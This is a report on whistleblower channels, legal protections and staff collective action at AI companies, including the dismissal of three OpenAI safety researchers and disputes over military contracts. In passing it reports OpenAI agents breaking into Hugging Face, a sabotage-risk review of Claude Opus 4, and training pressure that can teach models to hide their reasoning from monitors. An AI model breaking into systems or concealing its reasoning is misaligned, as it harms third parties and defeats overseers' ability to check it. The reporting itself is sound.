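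AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but found no right of appeal, no way for employees to take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. Mira Murati had complained that Altman misled her about a safety review. Without a separate process, an employee who suspected the same thing today would be reporting the chief executive to people who work for him.

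Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's 2024 channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the employee sued. The Compliance team now has the central role, but AIWI could not tell from the policy how independent it is, and OpenAI (2026) still lists Legal among the teams that handle potential violations. AIWI also noted that promises in a company policy are often not legally binding, and that the policy omits some updates to employees and directors that California law requires, though it acknowledged that OpenAI may provide these in practice.

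AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites figures on people who took their concerns to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. About 75% of those whose cases succeeded had first reported inside their company, but people who had reported internally made up 95% of the retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't.

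The two figures describe different groups, so that ratio is only a rough guide. Part of the gap exists because a company can't punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about. An employee gives up that protection if she reports internally under her own name, but keeps some of it if she uses the hotline.

Protection from retaliation is also hard to check from outside. The Future of Life Institute's index records that OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denied. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Whether a dismissal breaks the policy therefore depends on why the company dismissed the person, and the company has most of the evidence.

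### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that the people who handle reports could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. Their other answers differed widely. Google DeepMind claimed the strictest timetable, under which it would acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the person who reported the concern had the right to escalate it or go to a regulator. OpenAI and xAI had no timetable.

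xAI's answers described the weakest protection. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of the law, not breaches of its own safety framework, and did not name any specific form of retaliation that it prohibited. Apart from those answers, xAI has said little more than that employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Outsiders can't compare Google DeepMind's answers to the Future of Life Institute with the policies behind them. The company said it had a public whistleblowing policy and linked to Google's code of conduct, which lists ways to report concerns and bans retaliation. The institute decided that this was not a public whistleblowing policy because the more detailed rules remained internal. Its president, Max Tegmark, still told Fortune (2025) that Google's openness on the subject was an example of the industry improving.

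Meta did not answer that survey but answered the next one. Its code of conduct mentions a whistleblower and complaint policy that the public cannot read. The institute's 2026 index rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who had promised not to criticise the company. For governance and accountability overall, the reviewers gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

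Those grades also cover company structure, so they are only a loose guide to how well a company's hotline works. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and survey answers. A company that writes a thorough policy but ignores every report could score higher on policy quality than one that handles reports well but publishes nothing.

### How many people use these channels?

One of the few public figures on concerns reported inside AI companies comes from a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the assessment or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible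 Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the safeguards against them.

A count of zero reports can mean that there was nothing to report, or that people noticed problems and didn't use the reporting channel. Suppose three breaches occurred, one employee noticed each of them, and each employee had a one-in-five chance of making a formal report. The chance of no reports at all would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

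METR's questions during its review also exposed an error, despite the lack of reports. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. The error may not have broken any rule, and perhaps no employee had noticed it.

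OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Anthropic promised in its December 2025 policy to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. AIWI considered this a first among leading AI companies, although it did not know what Anthropic would measure. The most useful figures would be the number of reports, the share that investigators confirmed, and the number that changed a decision. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a channel works or staff have given up on it.

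### Do hotlines work?

Ordinary companies provide the best evidence in favour of internal channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports from employees of American public companies. The data came from NAVEX, which provides Anthropic's reporting system. Stubben and Welch compared how heavily employees used their company's reporting system with what later happened to the company in court.

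An increase of one standard deviation in internal reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one with clearly heavy reporting, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less money paid in settlements over three years. One plausible reason is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. If so, executives are wrong to worry when the number of reports rises, or to be proud when there are none.

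The study can't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Employees are more likely to report problems to managers they trust, and trustworthy managers probably attract fewer lawsuits anyway. The researchers could adjust for differences such as company size, but honesty and competence are much harder to measure, so a company that installed a hotline and changed nothing else might see no benefit.

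The link may also be weaker for AI safety. Companies usually want to know about theft or harassment because stopping it saves them money. But if an employee reports that a profitable model needs three more months of testing, leadership would have to give up revenue now to reduce a risk that falls largely on other people. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of success here, since those people may never be able to sue.

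### Settling it in conversation

Both companies expect staff to raise most safety concerns long before anyone contacts a hotline. OpenAI tells staff that these concerns are often best discussed during research, product development and launches, because resolving them takes a lot of context. One Anthropic employee who tried out the formal process said he would actually just post in whichever chat channel seemed most suitable. He said colleagues occasionally raised RSP questions this way, and he was confident that more serious reports would be welcome.

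Raising a concern in the team chat has considerable advantages. If the tester posts a message at ten in the morning, the team might run the missing test by evening, whereas OpenAI's misconduct process allows 30 days for an update. The people in the chat know the model and can tell her at once if she has overlooked something. She can get leadership to change course, perhaps by delaying the release for a day, without anyone having to make an accusation.

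Anthropic also has a sensible reason not to count informal conversations as reports. If every remark about the RSP set off an investigation, staff would hesitate to ask whether a test had been run. But the board may never hear about these conversations. If a quarterly update lists two formal reports, directors can't tell whether staff resolved another 20 concerns informally or raised them without result.

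The claim that open debate settles most concerns is hard to test for the same reason. Chat messages may survive, but outsiders can't see them, and nobody publishes a count of how the arguments ended. Companies can point to employees who say they feel free to speak, and some of them surely are. But the Dutch healthcare survey suggested that staff don't always notice when a manager is ignoring them, and people who are afraid to speak in a meeting are unlikely to admit it.

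Informal debate also works best for people leadership already respects. The Anthropic employee said he would be comfortable raising any concern he could imagine with either of the Amodeis, in person or in writing. A contractor in her second month who suspects that a senior colleague skipped a test may be much less comfortable posting that where the whole team can see it.

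## What protects employees who take a concern outside the company?

An employee who could go to a regulator has more influence inside the company, even if she never goes. Suppose a tester tells her managers that nobody has run a required cyberattack test. Running it would delay the release by a day and cost $2m, while an outside investigation would cost the company $50m in legal fees, lost customers and further delay. If her managers think there is a 2% chance that she will go to a regulator, the expected cost of ignoring her is $1m, less than the cost of the test, and they may take the risk. At 10%, the expected cost is $5m, so running the test is cheaper. Legal protection raises that chance, and she can use the protection without resigning.

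Reporting outside the company also reveals concerns that executives do not pass on. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 about events before the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in August, when it answered an earlier letter from the congressman who led the group.

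### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency or a superior about something she reasonably believes is unlawful. A researcher who thinks a model gives amateurs too much help with biology may have no illegal act to report, because no law sets out how reliably a model must refuse such requests.

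Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, imagined an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body, and concluded that it was unclear whether federal law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Protections for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. All three writers want stronger laws, and Koch founded AIWI, but the gap they describe is hard to dispute.

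Securities law protects some of these employees, because misleading investors about a danger can be illegal even when the danger itself is not. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a superior, a federal agency or Congress. Anthropic's staff came under that law when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. If the company's prospectus described a safety test that never took place, an employee could report that it had misled investors without proving that the model was dangerous.

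The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also award people who report such violations 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1m. But Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, reports that these awards fell steeply to $60m in the 2025 financial year.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, and Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2m.

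Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released most former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their equity. Altman's reply did not settle the complaint, because a clause like this mainly affects people who sign and stay quiet, and the company never has to enforce it against them.

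In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede such reports, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. According to the law firm Debevoise, the SEC has since put less effort into enforcing that rule.

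Meanwhile, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
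3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company has good reason to resist the fourth principle, because it lets the employee decide when the other processes have failed, and a disclosure to the press can't be undone. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, but the hotline led to the company, and the signatories had also asked for a route to someone outside it.

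### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the largest models from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers, and from using contracts or policies to prevent those reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A safety tester would qualify, but a sales manager who heard about the same danger probably wouldn't, nor would a contractor.

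The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high. An employee's concern that a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves might not meet it, even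 if hundreds were at risk, because the harm would happen in many separate conversations rather than a single incident.

The tester concerned about the missing cyberattack test has an easier case. Leaving out a test that the company promised in its published framework could break SB 53, so she would not have to predict 50 deaths. But if the company first removed the promise from its framework, leaving out the test might become lawful, and she would have to show a catastrophic risk.

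Developers with annual revenue above $500m must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person.

An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees because the company usually holds most of the evidence. The fines for breaking the act's safety rules are modest, however, at no more than $1m per violation. In the tester example, most of the $50m that made her threat effective would therefore have to come from publicity, customers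 and delay.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees. These summaries could provide some of the first public figures on how often AI safety staff go to a regulator.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, so it protects many more people than SB 53. They can report to a public authority without first reporting internally, and the authority must normally tell them within three months what it has done.

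Employees still need reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred. But the directive defines a breach to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, as well as plainly unlawful conduct. The AI Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society. Skipping a cyberattack test might well breach that duty, even though it breaks no specific rule about such tests.

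The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office afterwards. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but European law would probably not stop an American employer from firing her for it.

New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. They must normally try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. Illinois, which also has a frontier AI safety law, amended its general whistleblower act in 2024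 to cover similar dangers, effective January 2025. Both states therefore protect some reports about AI that California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not.

### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies nationwide. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law and of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, which would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

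The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In June, he and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But a vote to begin debating that bill failed in July, and the Senate had not started by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

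Congress could also weaken existing protections. The first draft of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That might have removed SB 53's whistleblower protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

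### Telling a regulator, an evaluator or a journalist

Suppose the tester works in San Francisco and the company's published framework promised the missing test. If she tells the state's attorney general, both SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law protect her. If a colleague in payroll told the attorney general the same thing, only the general law would protect him. If the framework had never promised the test, the payroll colleague would have little protection, and the tester would need to show a catastrophic risk to be protected under SB 53.

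She could instead tell METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. METR may understand the problem within minutes, while a state lawyer might need weeks and a consultant. But METR is neither a government agency nor her superior, so California law does not protect her. The New York and Illinois laws and the federal bill would not help either. She is safe only if the company has authorised the conversation, and the company decides what that authorisation covers.

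If she tells a journalist, American whistleblower law will generally not protect her, though labour law may protect some things staff say together about their working conditions. She also risks a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not for disclosing it to a newspaper. In Paris, the law could protect her for going to the press if the authorities had failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believed the danger to the public was imminent.

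| | Block or delay | See the facts | Safe from removal | Reach someone who can overrule | Outside record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (California's attorney general) | No; can seek fines | Can investigate | Yes, for safety staff and for reports of illegality | Courts | Annual summary from 2027 |
| Outside evaluator | No | What the company agrees to share | Only if the company authorised the contact | Can advise the company | Reports, sometimes with redactions |
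| Journalist | No | What sources provide | Rarely in the US; as a last resort in the EU | Public and politicians | Published story |

There are reasons to protect reports to regulators more strongly than reports to private evaluators or journalists. A regulator can demand documents and must answer to the public, while a private evaluator might mishandle a secret and a journalist's job is to publish. A leak could do serious damage, since a model's design could be worth billions to a competitor. But these rules encourage the employee to report to the outsider with the most authority, who may be the least able to tell whether she is right. They also leave her unprotected if she reports to the outsiders whom AI companies increasingly invite in.

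### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. Some of the work involved an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI did not name the researchers, but The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The BBC, in a report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, said it understood that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, but it did not identify a source.

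The Wall Street Journal later published a fuller account, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

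All three researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The researchers give different accounts of what OpenAI told them.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really dismissed for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

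Balesni had been arguing for an industry agreement not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He said he had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he had shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

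Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had needed that access for earlier work and said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," they wrote. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that Signal was not an approved app, but using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It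 has not said publicly what the information was, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers' public posts fit either side's account. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI can point out that it kept them on after those posts. The researchers can answer that OpenAI would not tolerate contact with outsiders who could check its claims. A record of what each of them shared and what OpenAI had authorised would be the most useful evidence, but outsiders don't have one.

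OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had worked on its Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner later said that a memo he had sent to the board about security was part of the reason. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz cites Aschenbrenner's case as a reason to distrust the company's account of the later dismissals, but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for withholding the details.

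SB 53 might help the three researchers, mainly because it can protect a warning to a superior at OpenAI. It does not protect their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. If one of the researchers showed that an internal warning met the act's danger test and contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Mishandling confidential information could be a legitimate reason for dismissal, so a court would have to examine the evidence that OpenAI has kept private.

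### After the dismissals

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with those outsiders.

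OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, and it later made agreements with four outside organisations. Those agreements may address the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to exclude evaluators. But OpenAI had promised in September to admit evaluators and said on 9 October that it was already finalising the contracts, so the agreements don't show that the letter changed anything.

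In their letter of 29 October, the 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. Democrats were in the minority in the House when they wrote, but they will control it from January 2027, and the majority on a committee can issue subpoenas.

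Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right. If OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing the three but won't explain them, other employees still can't tell which conversations are safe. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Without the staff's help, evaluators can still read files, but they may not know which ones matter.

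Anthropic has given its employees somewhat clearer instructions. In October it announced that staff from METR would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and that its own employees should share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. The exception for model design covers the kind of information at the centre of OpenAI's leak investigation. An Anthropic researcher who worried that a new design would be harder to monitor might not be able to describe it to METR, though she would know the rule before she spoke.

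## When have staff acting together changed a company's decision?

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in one day. It would have found 300 much harder to replace, which is one reason dissenters try to act together. Doing so raises C, the harm that dissenters could do by leaving or refusing to work, and makes it harder to single anyone out for punishment. Fortune (2023) reported that the threat of losing skilled staff defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023, but the employees threatening to leave wanted their chief executive back. Staff who want leadership to give something up have had less success.

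### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When employees found out, around 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following year. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* notes that Google also published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

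The protest was probably the main reason Google gave up the contract, because Google wanted the work and dropped it within months of the letter. The contract's small size could also explain the decision, as Google's head of cloud computing reportedly told staff that it was worth only $9m. But leaked emails suggested that executives hoped the work would grow to $250m a year. Academics and journalists criticised the project too, though mostly after the employees' objections had leaked.

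The victory didn't last. Google removed the weapons commitment from its website in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites a report that the Pentagon's deals with AI companies rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". However, the companies have no right to veto what the government does. Google went ahead with the deal even though more than 600 of its employees signed a letter against it.

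Fewer people signed in 2026 than in 2018, out of a much larger workforce, and they had more reason to worry about their jobs. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 over protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract to supply Israel's government with cloud computing and AI, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia University, told Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, that years of layoffs have left tech workers feeling much more precarious. Google also had more to lose by refusing a deal, because its main competitors were signing similar ones.

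Project Maven continued without Google. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the US has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war. Google's staff changed what their employer did for several years but could not stop the military from finding another supplier.

### The Pentagon's demands of Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without a human operator. The department had accepted both bans in a contract worth up to $200m. Dario Amodei refused to drop them.

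A coalition of labour groups then asked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to refuse the same terms. Futurism reported that the groups represented more than 700,000 workers. That figure counts the groups' members rather than people who signed the letter, so it is weak evidence of how many would have stopped work over the issue.

The groups were right that if one company refuses alone, it loses the contract to a competitor and the military gets its AI anyway. If every leading company refuses, the military has to accept their limits or do without their AI. A joint refusal briefly seemed possible. The day before the Pentagon's deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company also opposed mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines".

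President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department cancelled Anthropic's contract and later signed one with OpenAI that allows AI to select and attack targets autonomously, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. OpenAI could cite the reported requirement for human oversight. By May, all four companies the groups had appealed to had agreed to supply the military.

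Altman's memo is poor evidence that the letter constrained OpenAI. He wrote that the company had "long believed" in these limits, so he may not have needed persuading, and he affirmed them before they had caused OpenAI any loss.

Anthropic's leadership had decided on its own to refuse, but its staff may have made that decision harder to reverse. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers later complicated the company's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Staff can hold executives to a position they have already taken in public more easily than they can persuade them to adopt a new one.

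### A union at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London turned to a union after petitions failed. One employee told The National that leadership had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. In April 2026 the Communication Workers Union asked its members at DeepMind whether it should seek recognition, and 98% said yes. It and another union, Unite, then wrote to Google asking to represent at least 1,000 staff.

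The employees want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons commitment and set up an independent ethics body. They also want an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Some have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop making significant improvements to products such as Gemini.

Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionise". This was a fair point, because only existing union members had voted. If 200 of the 1,000 staff were members, for example, 98% of the members would be 196 people, fewer than one in five staff.

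Several meetings followed without an agreement. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles disputes over union recognition. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a WIRED report, quotes a union officer who said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind answered that it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset". By 1 December staff were preparing for a ballot of 1,200 people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article for a pro-union publication.

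The campaign has not changed Google's military contracts, and winning the ballot might not change them either. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind thinks it would only have to negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also reports that British law limits unions to matters like working conditions, and that a union could give Google a reason to invest less in Britain. The right to refuse certain projects may be the most achievable demand, since it concerns employees' own duties. Google could also discuss its contracts voluntarily, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

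Some smaller changes have explanations other than collective staff action. DeepMind is considering removing a lifelong ban on criticising the company from its employment contracts, after a researcher resigned and published her contract. In November Google let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes that to a new law giving unions access to workplaces.

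### A letter that leadership signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people signed it, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*.

Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic pointed out in a public statement that its chief executive had signed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

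Both competing companies endorsed slowing down, but neither had to delay a model, give up a contract or spend much money. In the inequality p × C > V, V is what leadership gives up by yielding. Here it was close to zero, so leadership would have yielded to almost any pressure, or to none. If staff persuaded the companies, this would be the largest success on this list, but the endorsements could also have happened if staff had no power or already agreed with their executives.

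At Anthropic, the most likely explanation seems to be that leadership already agreed with the letter. Amodei had called for regulation before, and he was one of the petitioners. At OpenAI, the chief scientist and the chief research officer signed. The letter also appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when refusing to endorse it would have looked bad.

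The letter asked so little of the companies themselves for a good reason, since a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a republished New York Times report, reports that companies feared Chinese competition and worried that agreeing among themselves to pause could break antitrust law. Governments can solve both problems better than any employer can. The demand could also hurt the companies later, since a government with the tools to slow AI development might use them on Anthropic and OpenAI.

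The endorsements may therefore have been useful even if nobody had to fight for them, because an employee who objects to a rushed training run can now remind executives of what they signed. Whether this works will only become clear when pacing requires the companies to give something up. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, a promise that commits it to nothing until the rivals agree. OpenAI and Anthropic made a more demanding promise the same month, when they said they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By then, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned and politicians were calling for investigations, so the letter was only one of several pressures on the companies.

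### Greg Brockman's donations

The strongest case for staff influence in 2026 concerns a political donation. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25m to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25m in 2026.

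OpenAI employees complained that the donation looked like their leadership's attempt to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, who runs the company's political work, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group. This account comes from one employee, who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Nobody has published a count of how many staff objected.

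On 1 June OpenAI said in a blog post that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC he and his wife funded had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said the couple had no plans to donate more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays the message, which The New York Times obtained and published in September. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

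Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff, and the evidence for this is better than usual. The couple abandoned a plan they had publicly announced, and Brockman wrote at the time that a reason was his colleagues. He wrote this in a private message, so he probably wasn't trying to impress voters or journalists.

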